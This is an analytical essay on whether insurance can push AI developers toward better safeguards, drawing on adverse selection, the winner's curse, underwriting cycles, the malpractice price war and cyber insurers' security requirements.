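Harvard University's health plans are a clear example of a shared price unravelling. Harvard stopped giving larger subsidies to its more generous plans, which made the most generous one cost employees about $500 more a year. The employees who left that plan were four to five years younger on average than those who stayed, and had lower medical costs. The insurer knew everyone's age, but its contract did not allow it to use age in setting premiums. A lax AI insurer that chooses not to ask about safeguards would similarly be unable to use them in setting premiums.

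The Israeli results suggest that customers learn about their risk from experience. New drivers who chose more cover were no riskier than other new drivers, probably because they didn't yet know how well they drove. A developer with a new kind of AI agent may not know its risk either until the agent has been running for a while. Unlike a new driver, though, the developer has its own test results.

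Israeli insurers at that time could not check a driver's claims record with other companies, and drivers with bad records tended to move to a new insurer. Similarly, an AI insurer that doesn't ask about past incidents could attract the developers that have had them. An insurer that studies its customers can also profit from private records. In another study that Cohen and Siegelman describe, an insurer made higher profits on long-standing customers with good records because its rivals could not see those records. The strict AI insurer would lose this advantage if its rivals could see who had passed its audit. The rivals could then offer the same developers full cover for little more than $1 million without auditing anyone.

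Sometimes the safest customers buy the most insurance. In one American study of long-term care insurance, some people bought it because they expected to need care and others because they were cautious. The cautious ones were less likely to need care, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) criticise older models for letting customers differ in only one respect, despite evidence that people have several kinds of private information. If the most cautious AI developers have the best safeguards and also want the most cover, a lax insurer might have safer customers than its weak screening would suggest.

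A positive result in these tests is also hard to interpret because moral hazard can produce the same pattern. A strict insurer that picks out careful customers would still have to keep them careful after insuring them.

Almost all of this evidence concerns households and farmers, who may behave differently from companies buying liability insurance. In 1987 the law professor George Priest blamed adverse selection for the American liability insurance crisis of the mid-1980s, in which premiums jumped and insurers withdrew some kinds of cover. Others dispute this. Cohen and Siegelman say that policy arguments about adverse selection have relied mainly on theory, and recommend studying each market separately. Nobody seems to have done this for AI insurance, which has few past claims to study.

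### How much AI systems differ

Trout and colleagues argue that AI insurance has a high risk of adverse selection by default, because developers know much more about their systems than insurers do. Trout's employer has a commercial interest here, but there is independent evidence that safeguards differ widely between systems of similar ability.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports extracting very different amounts of copyrighted text from four commercial models, but does not claim that this ranks the models' overall risk. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under the same conditions. It broke the safeguards of two models for less than $300 each and did not break those of the other two. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between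 AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with the worst results among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

These tests measure particular weaknesses, and no one has shown how closely they predict insurance claims. A model that is easy to misuse for an attack might still handle refunds reliably. The results are public, so if they do predict claims, insurers can use them at little or no cost. If a lax insurer ignored them, its rivals could easily use them to find its safest customers.

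Differences that only the developer knows about are harder to price. Trout and colleagues compare two voice agents that give customers financial advice. One has a reliable filter on what it says and suitable human oversight, and the other has neither. Both could run on the same model, in which case an insurer that asked only about the model would charge the same premium for each.

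## Why do insurers sell cover below its expected cost?

To beat the strict insurer on a $100 million policy, the lax insurer has to charge less than $2.3 million for cover with expected claims of $4 million. Insurers have underpriced cover on this scale before, and some of them probably did so knowingly.

### The winner's curse

Suppose several lax insurers quote for the developer without safeguards. The true chance of failure is 4% a year, but the insurers have few past claims to learn from, and their estimates are spread evenly between 2% and 6%. The estimates are correct on average, but the developer buys the cheapest policy, so the insurer with the lowest estimate sets the price. With five insurers, the lowest estimate averages about 2.7%, and with ten, about 2.4%. The insurer that makes the sale has usually done so because it underestimated the risk, a problem called the winner's curse.

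| Number of lax insurers | Average lowest price for $100 million of cover | Chance that it beats the strict offer of $2.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.0 million | 8% |
| 2 | $3.3 million | 14% |
| 5 | $2.7 million | 32% |
| 10 | $2.4 million | 54% |

If the strict insurer prices correctly, it will lose this developer to one of ten lax insurers more often than not, even though none of the ten is reckless.

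The name "winner's curse" comes from a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who worked for an oil company and wanted to explain the poor returns on offshore drilling rights. Two companies' estimates for the same site sometimes differed tenfold, according to the GIRO Working Party's *Winner's Curse* (2009), a report by British actuaries.

An experienced bidder knows that if it beats four rivals, all four thought the risk was higher, so its own estimate is probably too low. In the example, it should add about 1.3 percentage points to its estimate before quoting. If all five insurers did this, the lowest quote would average 4% and the winner would break even. With nine rivals, an insurer should add about 1.6 points, so more competition should make each insurer add a larger margin.

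An insurer that corrects alone loses most of its customers. If only one of the five added 1.3 points, it would win about 3% of customers instead of 20%, and its average price for those customers would still be slightly too low, at $3.8 million. The GIRO Working Party found a similar pattern when it simulated a market of four insurers. When one raised its prices by 10%, its market share fell from 25% to 8%, and its loss ratio improved by less than half as much as would be expected from the price rise alone.

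Smith (2024), in *Insurance Ratemaking and Auction Theory*, calculates how far two insurers competing to sell workers' compensation cover should raise their quotes above their cost estimates. Each insurer's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between $1.50 and $2.50 per $100 of payroll, and the true expected cost is the average of the two estimates. If both insurers quote their estimates, the winner's price is on average 8.3% below the cost. In equilibrium, each insurer quotes halfway between its own estimate and $2.50, so an estimate of $1.50 becomes a quote of $2.00 and an estimate of $2.50 is unchanged. The increase is largest for the customers who look safest, because the insurer is most likely to have misjudged them.

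This is a problem for regulation by insurance, because a customer who impresses one underwriter gets only half the discount that underwriter's estimate justifies. But in Smith's model, if both insurers always reached the same estimate, they would quote that estimate as their price, and the customer would get the full discount. A developer may therefore earn a larger discount from evidence of safety that all insurers can see and trust than from one insurer's private opinion.

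Better information does not necessarily win an insurer more business either. In another of the GIRO Working Party's simulations, one insurer made pricing errors half as large as everyone else's. It had the lowest loss ratio but lost market share, because less accurate rivals kept undercutting it by mistake. Against six such rivals, it could cut all its prices by 4%, win an equal share of the market and still have a better loss ratio than they did. A strict insurer that learns more from its audits might do the same, if the audits cost less than the advantage is worth.

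Insurers in an old and stable market may correct for the winner's curse without meaning to. Their claims records come from the policies they won, so prices based on those records already include the effect of past underestimates. Some insurers also seem to correct for it deliberately. LAist's *There's another reason for high home insurance rates* describes home insurers that have only coarse wildfire data, assume they are winning the riskier houses, and charge more as a result. AI insurance is too new for claims records to correct its prices.

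### Buying customers and claims data

An insurer may also knowingly sell a policy at a loss because it hopes to earn the money back later. It has to spend money to find a new customer and assess the risk, and customers often renew without shopping around. Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, note that the best strategy may then be to charge less than cost in the first year and more than cost at renewal.

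If the lax insurer sold its $4 million policy for $3 million, it would lose $1 million in the first year. It would have to renew at $4.3 million for more than three years to recover the loss, and a rival could offer the developer a lower price at each renewal. The strategy works better if the insurer learns something about the customer that its rivals can't see, as in the study of private claims records that Cohen and Siegelman describe.

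Another reason to underprice in a new market is to collect claims data. An insurer with many customers finds out sooner which AI systems fail and what the failures cost, and can use this to price later policies. But if the lax insurer sold ten such policies a year at a loss of $1 million each, it would lose $50 million over five years and observe only about two failures. It would learn much faster from thousands of small policies for refund agents, which produce smaller and more frequent claims. Underpricing to collect data therefore makes more sense for everyday AI failures than for catastrophes.

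### Claims that arrive years later

Insurers collect premiums upfront but may not pay claims for years. GAO's *Medical Malpractice Insurance* (2003), a report by the US Congress's investigative office, says that claims against doctors take more than five years to resolve on average, and sometimes eight to ten. Until then, the insurer estimates what it will pay and sets money aside as a reserve. If the estimate is too low, the insurer appears profitable and may keep selling at the same price. Competitors that see its accounts may also conclude that the price is adequate.

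The delay also makes underpricing hard to recognise, because insurers can invest the premiums in the meantime. If an insurer will pay $4 million of claims in five years and can earn 6% a year, it needs about $3 million today, which is a fair premium before expenses. If interest rates fall to 3%, the fair premium rises to about $3.5 million. GAO estimated that a drop of one percentage point in investment returns would require large malpractice insurers to raise premiums by about 4.5%.

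An insurer in trouble can use new premiums to pay old claims. The GIRO Working Party gives the example of HIH, a large Australian insurer that undercut its rivals in public liability insurance during the 1990s. Competitors began to withdraw or raise their prices late in the decade, but HIH kept its prices low because it needed cash to meet growing losses. After it collapsed, the remaining insurers raised prices sharply, and some sports clubs and community groups could not find affordable cover.

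AI insurance will probably have some claims that arrive quickly and others that take years. A shop soon notices when an AI agent gives refunds it shouldn't, so an insurer that underprices this risk should find out within a year or two. Bad advice from an AI system might lead to lawsuits years later, and by then the insurer could have sold several more years of cover at too low a price.

### Pay by volume

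The person who sets the price may not bear the loss. If underwriters' bonuses depend on sales, they gain from every policy they sell and may have changed jobs before the claims arrive. The same problem can arise with a managing general agent, a firm that underwrites policies for an insurer that carries the risk.

Suppose an agent earns a commission of 20% of premiums. If it sells the $4 million risk for $3 million, it earns $600,000, while the insurer expects to lose $1.6 million after paying the commission. If the agent holds out for an adequate price and loses the customer, it earns nothing. The agent also has little reason to insist on safeguards that might drive the customer away. The insurer could tie part of the commission to profits, but when claims are slow to arrive, it would not know those profits for years.

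Insurers sometimes also pay brokers extra commissions based on the volume or profitability of the business they bring. The GIRO Working Party summarises an argument by the economists David Cummins and Neil Doherty that profit-based commissions can lower prices for good reasons. Brokers know more about their customers than insurers do, so a broker with a stake in the insurer's profits has a reason to bring it good risks. The insurer is then less exposed to the winner's curse and can quote less cautiously. These arguments about incentives don't establish how much underpricing volume-based pay causes.

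### The underwriting cycle

Periods of underpricing, called soft markets, often end with sudden price rises, called hard markets. Insurers call this alternation the underwriting cycle, and many in the industry believe it is regular. *"Crises" in Medical Malpractice Insurance* (Harrington, Danzon and Epstein, 2008) reports that a full cycle in that market has taken roughly a decade. But its detailed data, from 1981 to 2003, include only two soft and two hard markets, and *Loss Ratio Dynamics* (2022) reports finding no cycles, though it allows that they may exist.

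One explanation, which Ralph Winter and Anne Gron developed separately, is that insurers run short of capital. Malpractice insurers generally try to hold about as much capital as they collect in premiums each year. If an insurer with $100 million in capital and $100 million in annual premiums unexpectedly loses $30 million, it can safely collect only about $70 million in premiums the next year. When many insurers suffer such losses together, cover becomes scarce and prices rise.

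Insurers could raise new capital, but this is expensive. *Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows* (Cummins and Danzon, 1997) quotes Winter on the "round-trip" cost of paying out earnings and then raising the same amount from investors. In good years, insurers therefore prefer to keep spare capital for the next shortage. This spare capital leads them to compete harder for customers, and prices fall.

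This theory explains hard markets better than soft ones. Harrington and Danzon report that Gron found little evidence that changes in capital affected prices in soft markets, and that Winter's own results for the early and mid-1980s did not fit the theory. In a 2004 study of malpractice insurance, Danzon and colleagues found no evidence that losses of capital raised premiums, although these losses may have led some insurers to leave particular states.

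David Cummins and François Outreville suggested in 1987 that delays in data and regulation alone might cause a cycle. Insurers set prices from out-of-date claims data, regulators may take months to approve a change, and most policies then last a year. Prices would therefore lag behind costs even if every insurer made the best use of what it knew. But delays that affect all insurers equally cannot explain why some charge much less than others for the same risk.

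### Who cut prices in the early 1980s?

The third explanation is that some insurers charge too little and others follow. Harrington and Danzon tested part of it with data on general liability insurance, which covers businesses when they injure people or damage property. Premiums fell in the early 1980s, and by 1983 and 1984 they were too low to cover claims and operating expenses, even with investment income. Prices then rose sharply in 1985 and 1986, during the liability crisis that George Priest blamed on adverse selection.

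Harrington and Danzon considered two reasons why an insurer might charge too little. The first is that the insurer is reckless because it has little to lose if it fails. Its customers may not care, since state guarantee funds would pay at least part of their claims. Economists also call this moral hazard, although here the insurer is the careless party. The second reason is that the insurer is poorly informed and suffers the winner's curse, which is most likely if it is inexperienced.

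In either case, sounder insurers might cut their own prices. They have already paid to find and assess their customers, and they would lose the profits from future renewals if those customers left. It can be worth keeping a customer for a year or two at a price that would be too low in the long run.

The researchers could not see the prices insurers charged for comparable policies, so they looked for two signs of underpricing. The first was rapid growth in premiums, since low prices should attract customers. The second was a large increase, over the following five years, in the insurer's estimate of its claims. A poorly informed insurer would underestimate its claims by mistake, while a reckless one would understate them to hide its underpricing. In both cases, the estimate would have to rise as the claims came in.

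They collected these figures for about 240 insurers in each year from 1980 to 1982, and checked which kinds of insurer showed both signs.

| Kind of insurer | Did its claims estimates rise more? | Did it grow faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy user of reinsurance | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual | No, less | No, slower |
| New to general liability insurance | No | In two of the three years |
| Less specialised in general liability | No clear difference | In two of the three years |

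The first two results point to recklessness, because reckless insurers could use reinsurance to make rapid growth look safer than it was, and mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) have less reason to gamble. New and less specialised insurers should have suffered most from the winner's curse. They sometimes grew faster, but they did not have to raise their claims estimates by more than other insurers did. The researchers concluded that recklessness had led to low prices and found no good evidence that inexperience had.

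The test of inexperience was fairly weak, though, because only 16 to 25 insurers a year counted as new, and they had less than 4% of the market. Across all insurers, growth and rising claims estimates went together in each of the three years, as either explanation would predict. The link for 1980 and 1981 was weaker when the researchers left out a few unusual insurers.

Much of the underpricing also surprised the whole industry, so a few reckless sellers could not have directly caused all of it. For accidents in 1982, the average insurer later raised its claims estimate by 39%, and half of all insurers raised theirs by at least 20%. Reinsurers had particularly large increases without growing any faster, which suggests bad luck or poor forecasts rather than unusually low prices.

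Harrington and Danzon did not test whether the cheap sellers led other insurers to lower their prices. Their method depends on differences between insurers, which would have disappeared if rivals had fully matched every price cut. But the GIRO Working Party's simulations show that the effect could be large. When two new insurers entered a market of two, one of the original insurers had to cut its prices by 8.6% to keep half the customers. Its loss ratio rose to 81.4% and its competitors' to 80%. If it had let customers go, the average loss ratio would have been 78.1%.

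### The malpractice price war

Malpractice insurance for American doctors went through a similar soft market in the 1990s. People in the industry told GAO, which studied seven states, that competition had kept premiums from rising between 1992 and 1998, although losses generally rose. Florida's largest insurer cut its rates for obstetricians and gynaecologists by about 3%.

In the late 1980s many insurers set aside more for claims than they turned out to need. As they corrected those estimates in the 1990s, the difference appeared in their accounts as profit. These gains and good investment returns allowed insurers to report profits while their new policies were becoming too cheap, which helped hide the underpricing. Using later information about claims and allowing for investment income, Harrington and colleagues estimate that the industry lost about 30 cents on every dollar of premiums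 for 1999.

Prices then rose quickly. Premiums in the typical state grew by 2% a year or less in 1996 and 1997, but by 17% to 18% in 2003, after inflation. The increases varied widely by location. GAO found that the largest insurer in Florida raised its price for general surgeons in Dade County by about 75% between 1999 and 2002, to $174,300 a year, while the largest insurer in Minnesota raised its price for the same specialty by only 2%, to $10,140.

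The St. Paul Companies, for decades the largest malpractice insurer, stopped selling the cover. In December 2001, it was adding $600 million to its malpractice reserves as it left the market (Insurance Journal, 2001). Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Grapple With Malpractice Crisis* (2002) puts St. Paul's malpractice loss for 2001 at $940 million. After leaving the market, the company took a further charge of $350 million at the end of 2003 (Insurance Journal, *The St. Paul to Increase Med-Mal Reserves*, 2004). Other large insurers, including PHICO and MIIX, also stopped selling malpractice cover.

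Harrington and colleagues repeated the earlier kind of test on malpractice insurers, using data from 1994 to 1999, to find out whether cheap sellers were responsible. Among growing insurers, the fastest-growing ones later had to raise their claims estimates the most. Between 1997 and 1999, an extra 10 percentage points of growth went with an extra 12 points on the loss ratio when the insurer revised its estimates. The pattern did not appear among shrinking insurers, perhaps because some were already in trouble and trying to sell less.

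Insurers that did not specialise in malpractice grew faster, and their claims estimates seem to have risen more, though the evidence for this is weaker. They may have known less about the risk or had less to lose, since doctors owned many of the specialists and wanted them to survive. The data cannot separate these explanations, so inexperience may have mattered more here than it seemed to in the early 1980s.

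Of ten insurers that later became insolvent, only three had grown significantly faster than similar insurers during the soft market, and five had grown significantly more slowly. St. Paul had also grown more slowly than similar insurers, so it was not rapidly winning business from them. It may have cut prices to keep its customers, or it may have misjudged its costs for reasons unrelated to competition.

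According to Harrington and colleagues, changes in expected claims and interest rates account for about three-quarters of the variation in malpractice premium growth from 1981 to 2003. Price cutting could have contributed, but not as the main cause of every rise and fall. They think it plausible that a few insurers selling cheaply led others to lower their prices and made the later increases worse, but they say further research is needed to measure the effect.

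A strict AI insurer might face the same pressure well before anyone could prove that its rivals were charging too little. *Underwriting Cycles and Business Strategies*, a paper for actuaries, argues that insurers that ignored the cycle lost money and market share. A strict insurer could keep its prices up and lose customers, as St. Paul may have done, or cut its prices and have less to spend on audits. It could also keep its customers by dropping some safety requirements, a change that would not immediately show up in its accounts.

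## What happened to security requirements in cyber insurance?

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking, data breaches and other failures of computer systems. Since 2019, cyber insurers have suffered heavy losses, demanded better security from their customers, and then spent several years undercutting each other. Their experience is probably the closest precedent for AI insurance.

A cyber insurer that wants to keep its customers can lower its price, widen its cover or require fewer security controls. If every insurer cut its prices by 20% and kept the same requirements, customers would save money and probably stay about as careful as before. Dropping the requirements would instead let careless companies get cover without improving their security.

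### Questionnaires and crude prices

The American government hoped early on that insurers would raise security standards. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought insurers, companies and security experts together to discuss how a stronger cyber insurance market might do this. Schwarcz and Wolff think regulators relied on the private sector for too long. State laws made companies report breaches of personal data, but companies did not have to report most other attacks. Regulators assumed that insurers and other businesses would collect the missing information.

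Companies kept attacks secret because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity, so insurers had little data on them. Most early policies therefore covered only data breaches, for which insurers had at least some figures. Insurers later covered more kinds of attack and built up their own claims records, but attackers kept changing their methods, so past claims were poor predictors of new ones.

Insurers usually judged a customer's security with a long questionnaire. It might ask whether the company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Schwarcz and Wolff say these forms often miss how a company has set up its safeguards. A company could truthfully answer yes and still have an old email system that lets people in with only a password.

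Since insurers couldn't measure security well, they set most premiums by the customer's revenue or industry. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) examined policies and pricing formulas that insurers had filed with American state regulators. It found that the formulas usually started from the customer's size and industry, though some also adjusted the premium for security. A customer whose premium didn't depend on its security had as little reason to pay for safeguards as the refund company with a flat premium.

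### The ransomware losses

Ransomware claims then rose much faster than insurers expected. *Soft Market Meets Rising Threats* (West, 2026) cites the insurance broker Howden's estimates of about 160 million attacks worldwide in 2019 and more than 250 million in 2020. The average ransom payment in the United States rose by 300%. According to AM Best, an agency that rates insurers, American cyber insurers' loss ratio rose from 44.6% in 2019 to 66.9% in 2020.

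Insurers raised prices quickly. In a survey of brokers that West cites, average premiums rose by at least 15% in each quarter from the start of 2021 to the end of 2022, with the largest increase, 34.3%, in the last quarter of 2021. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

*Cygenesis* (2026), a report by Howden's reinsurance business, Howden Re, attributes this speed partly to the kind of loss. Ransomware mainly caused losses to the customer itself (first-party losses), such as the ransom and lost sales. Insurers settle these claims fairly quickly, so they soon saw that their prices were too low. They also had little experience of the risk, which made them raise prices more sharply.

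### Controls as a condition of cover

Insurers tightened their security requirements at the same time. West writes that they would not quote a price to a company without multi-factor authentication. They also made customers train their staff to recognise phishing messages, which criminals send to steal passwords or money, and offered discounts for software that detects intruders on a company's computers. Insurance Business' *Why this soft market could be the most dangerous yet for cyber* lists encryption, restrictions on powerful user accounts and a plan for responding to attacks among the minimum requirements of that period.

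This resembled what supporters of regulation by insurance describe, except that insurers relied more on refusing cover than on adjusting premiums for each safeguard. Cover was scarce, so a company that refused to adopt multi-factor authentication could not easily find another insurer. Maria Long of Resilience, a managing general agent, told West that the controls were "really the barrier to entry to get insurance".

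Security experts had recommended multi-factor authentication for years before 2020, but insurers made it a general condition of coverage only after large losses gave them a reason to require it and the power to insist on it.

### How far prices have fallen since

High premiums attracted new insurers and more capital. Long says brokers could then easily shop around for lower prices and wider cover.

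| Year | Loss ratio of US cyber insurers | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 66.9% | Rising sharply |
| 2021 | 65.5% | Rising sharply |
| 2022 | 44.6% | Still rising, by 15% in the last quarter |
| 2023 | 41.6% | Rising slowly in the first half |
| 2024 | 48.8% | Falling from the second quarter |
| 2025 | 53.0% | Falling |

All the figures are AM Best's. *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports the one for 2025, and West reports the others.

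Howden Re attributes the soft market to growth that insurers expected but did not get. In 2023 and 2024, insurers prepared to sell much more cover because they expected large companies to buy bigger policies and businesses outside the United States to start buying. Howden Re had forecast that the American share of the market would fall from about 70% to 53.7% by 2030, and now expects 65.4%. Insurers were offering too much cover to much the same customers, so prices fell.

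New insurers have mostly competed for new business and taken few customers from established insurers. By Howden Re's count, the five largest insurers' share of the market fell only from 33.4% to 32.1% over five years, and prices held up better for renewals than for customers new to an insurer. Serena France-Hayhurst of the broker Marsh says insurers compete especially hard for first-time buyers (Dyson, 2026). No cyber insurer has yet had a chance to improve these companies' security, so competition may be strongest where requirements could do the most good.

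Estimates of the fall in prices vary widely. *Cyber rates are falling but insurers are asking harder questions* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a figure from DUAL, a specialist underwriter, that international prices have fallen 43% since the last quarter of 2023. *Cyber's next phase starts here* (Howden Re, 2026) estimates that prices have fallen 24.5% outside the United States and 9.7% inside it since the start of 2024.

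DUAL and Howden Re may be looking at different customers. Even within Britain, France-Hayhurst reports an average fall of 7%, but falls of 12% for mid-sized customers and 19% for those with revenues between £1 billion and £5 billion. The two firms may also adjust differently for changes in cover and risk.

The size of the price cut affects how long the soft market can last. If claims stayed the same, DUAL's figure of 43% would raise a loss ratio of 40% to 70%, while Howden Re's figure of 24.5% would raise it to 53%. DUAL's warning that several markets could become unprofitable by 2027 is therefore more plausible on its own figure than on Howden Re's.

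In the United States, price cuts explain only part of the rise in the loss ratio. A price cut of 9.7% would have raised the ratio from 41.6% in 2023 to about 46%, but it rose to 53% in 2025. The rest of the increase presumably came from more or costlier claims, or from wider cover that the price figures do not fully capture. The association of American state insurance regulators reports that the number of claims rose by almost 40% in 2024, although the number of policies hardly changed (NAIC, 2025).

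Some of the price cuts may be justified. Howden attributed a 15% fall in prices from their 2022 peak to customers' better security as well as competition, according to Insurance Insider's *Cyber pricing drops 15% from 2022 peak*. A customer that has become safer should pay less under a risk-based premium, so falling prices alone don't show that insurers have become lax.

Reports disagree about whether the fall in prices is ending. AM Best found that American price cuts were steepest in the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. But the broker Lockton measured a median fall of only 0.5% in the first quarter of 2026, and expected prices to be flat or up to 5% higher in the second quarter. Insurance Insider's *Knowledge gap stymies cyber growth in middle market 'meatball'* reports that in October 2026 an underwriting manager at Axa XL, a large insurer, saw signs of prices firming. S&P Global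 Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes a gradual recovery in prices as more likely than years of losses followed by a sudden correction.

A correction could take longer than it did in 2020. Third-party claims, in which people other than the customer demand compensation, rose by 30% in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Someone whose data leaked may sue long after the attack, so insurers will learn more slowly whether they are charging enough. An AM Best analyst told Reinsurance News that prices rose immediately after the ransomware surge, but this time they were still falling as the loss ratio rose.

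### Wider cover, with gaps

Insurers have also competed by covering more. Long describes cyber policies that now pay for injuries, property damage and pollution caused by a cyberattack. Some restore the full policy limit after a claim in the same year, which Long says no insurer would have considered a couple of years earlier. An executive at the insurer Markel told Dyson that cover was "broader than ever".

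One popular extension covers business that a policyholder loses when an attack shuts down its supplier. After an attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped its production for more than a month in 2025, insurers also designed cover for small suppliers that lose sales when a large customer shuts down. S&P Global Ratings warns that such extensions link policyholders' losses, because a single failure can interrupt many businesses at once.

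In October 2026, however, *Cyber's soft market is masking a coverage squeeze* (Snape, 2026) warned that low premiums might be hiding exclusions and sublimits (lower limits for particular kinds of loss) for businesses that depend on outside technology. Both this warning and the reports of wider cover could be true, because an insurer can add cover for a supplier's failure but attach a small sublimit to it.

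Wider cover increases moral hazard but also gives the insurer a larger stake in prevention. If a policy has only a small sublimit for supplier failures, for example, the insurer has little reason to check how the customer would cope with losing its main software supplier.

### Did insurers drop their requirements?

Some people in the industry say security requirements have weakened. Summerfield, in *Cyber competition must not weaken underwriting discipline*, reports that some insurers have stopped requiring multi-factor authentication, and that brokers complain of questionnaires so short that insurers learn little from the answers. Summerfield is head of cyber at Pen Underwriting, which competes with the firms the article criticises.

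Scott Davies, a senior cyber underwriter at DUAL's British business, similarly says in Insurance Post's *Soft cyber market eroding underwriting discipline* that underwriters avoid questioning clients too closely because they might lose them. An opinion article from PLUS (2025), an American association for professional liability insurance, criticizes many insurers for drifting away from underwriting discipline.

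Others disagree. One underwriter quoted by Insurance Business in 2025 did not see controls getting weaker, but worried that they were not keeping up with attackers who use AI. S&P Global Ratings says insurers' enforcement of strong security requirements is one reason cyber insurance has stayed profitable. Lockton says that in 2026 underwriters are focusing more on customers' controls and less on keeping every customer.

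Rosanes reported in September 2026 that insurers increasingly want documented evidence that a customer's security is improving, instead of a completed checklist. A new service from the broker Aon prompted the article. The service helps clients fix weaknesses and produce such evidence, so Aon gains if insurers ask for it.

None of these people counted how many insurers had relaxed a requirement. Comparing the same insurers' application forms from 2022 and 2026 would give a much better answer, but nobody seems to have published one. The testimony is enough to show that some insurers asked for less in the soft market, but not that most did or that their customers then removed any safeguards.

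The accounts may also describe different customers. Summerfield says that competition is fiercest for small and medium-sized businesses. Insurers have little money to spend on checking these customers' security. Risk & Insurance gives an average US premium of $2,287 for a standalone cyber policy and $151 for cyber cover added to another business policy. At a loss ratio of 53%, about $71 of that $151 remains after claims to cover the insurer's other costs, including any security checks. A large company paying hundreds of thousands of dollars in premiums can expect an underwriter to read its documents.

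Where insurers stopped asking for multi-factor authentication, the change may have done little damage. West describes it as standard for any company that uses digital tools, and companies that already have it gain little by switching it off. The damage is probably greater among new companies and first-time insurance buyers, which insurers might otherwise have forced to adopt it.

A requirement can also weaken while its wording stays the same. The underwriter in Insurance Business says that the best security of 18 months earlier may no longer be enough. If an insurer still has the same requirements as in 2021, its standard is now lower relative to the attacks its customers face.

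### Scanning customers from outside

Many insurers now supplement the questionnaire with an external scan, in which software examines a company's websites and other systems reachable from the internet. The scan can find out-of-date software or a login page that anyone can reach, without the insurer having to ask the customer. Lockton reports that insurers increasingly build vulnerability scanning and automatic alerts into their policies.

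Scanning should survive competition better than long questionnaires or audits. It doesn't annoy customers, and each extra scan costs so little that an insurer can scan even companies that pay small premiums. In May 2026 the cyber insurer Beazley was promoting data-driven underwriting for small and medium-sized customers as a way to stay disciplined in the soft market (Luckham, 2026, *Beazley leaning on data-driven underwriting in soft market*).

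Advances in AI have made frequent checks more valuable. An annual questionnaire can't cover flaws discovered after the customer fills it in, and Howden Re says that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use by attackers has fallen sharply in two years. Tom Draper of Coalition, an underwriting agency known for scanning its customers' systems, told Dyson that insurers must look for weaknesses with tools as advanced as the attackers' or pay the resulting claims.

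But a scan detects only what is visible from outside. It generally can't show whether staff would recognise a fraudulent phone call or whether the company could restore its files from backups. An insurer that finds a weakness must also get the customer to fix it. If it threatens to cancel the policy, the customer may move to an insurer that would only send a warning email.

### Do the required controls reduce claims?

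Insurance Business says that the requirements of the hard market clearly improved customers' security and lowered insurers' loss ratios. The timing fits, since the loss ratio reported by AM Best fell by more than 20 percentage points between 2021 and 2022. But prices were also rising, and higher premiums reduce a loss ratio even if security doesn't improve.

By a rough calculation, price increases alone could explain the fall in loss ratios. In the survey that West cites, premiums rose by an average of 34.3% in the last quarter of 2021 and 15% in the last quarter of 2022. A company that renewed at both times with average increases would have paid 54% more than in 2020. If its expected claims had stayed the same, the increases would have cut a loss ratio of 66.9% to about 43%, slightly below the 44.6% that AM Best reported for 2022.

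Total claims did not fall either. West gives American cyber premiums of $2.7 billion in 2020 and $7.2 billion in 2022. Multiplying these by the loss ratios gives claims of roughly $1.8 billion and $3.2 billion. Insurers were selling more cover by 2022, so the increase does not show that customers became less safe. The controls may have prevented an even larger increase, but we can't tell from the industry totals.

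Coalition's own claims data look more favourable. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports figures from more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. In 2025 the share making a claim rose by 3%, to 1.54%, while the average loss per claim fell by 19%, to $116,000. The average loss per policyholder therefore fell by about 17%, to roughly $1,800.

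Coalition credits stronger security and faster responses to attacks. It sells security services along with its insurance, so it has an interest in that explanation. The figures compare one year with the next, not customers who adopted a security control with similar customers who didn't. Other possible explanations are that criminals changed their targets or that Coalition insured a different mix of businesses.

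The fall in ransom payments is also hard to credit to insurers' requirements. Howden Re finds that the number of posts on sites where criminals publish stolen data grew by 458% between 2020 and 2025, while the share of victims who pay fell considerably. It attributes the fall to greater resilience and to victims' awareness that paying may not help. Only greater resilience, such as having good backups that let a company restore its files without paying, could be a result of insurers' requirements. A company that refuses to pay because it distrusts the criminals may still suffer the damage.

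A convincing study would follow similar companies after only some of them had to adopt a security control. Simply comparing companies with and without multi-factor authentication could make it look more or less effective than it is. Careful companies that use it probably have several other safeguards, while some companies adopt it only because criminals have already attacked them.

Insurers' records are often too poor for such a study. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that insurers do not always know which safeguards a customer had when it was attacked, partly because lawyers keep this information out of the record. Many insurers therefore require firewalls, encryption and multi-factor authentication without good evidence about which of them works best.

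Better security has probably reduced some losses. Reinsurance News reports that AM Best also thinks customers' improved security is helping to contain losses, though AM Best attributes the improvement to greater awareness of the threat. It is unknown how much of the improvement came from insurers' requirements, since companies that watched ransomware shut down their competitors had their own reasons to improve security.

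### Will AI insurance repeat this record?

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it will, at least for most risks from AI systems that generate content or act on a user's behalf. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to learn from.

They argue first that insurers lack good records of AI incidents. Companies do not have to report many of these incidents, and even the victim may not know that AI was involved. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never find out. AI systems also change quickly, so insurers would struggle to predict future losses even with better records.

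Insurers would then have trouble judging each customer. Few have staff who can examine an AI system, and brokers would press them to keep any outside assessment short. If insurers set premiums by revenue and industry instead, a developer that invests in safety will pay the same as one that doesn't. Schwarcz and Wolff add that experts agree less about AI safeguards than about computer security, so insurers may also require the wrong safeguards.

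In reply, Trout argues that cyber insurers did spread a minimum set of controls, and that even crude prices limit the amount of risky activity.

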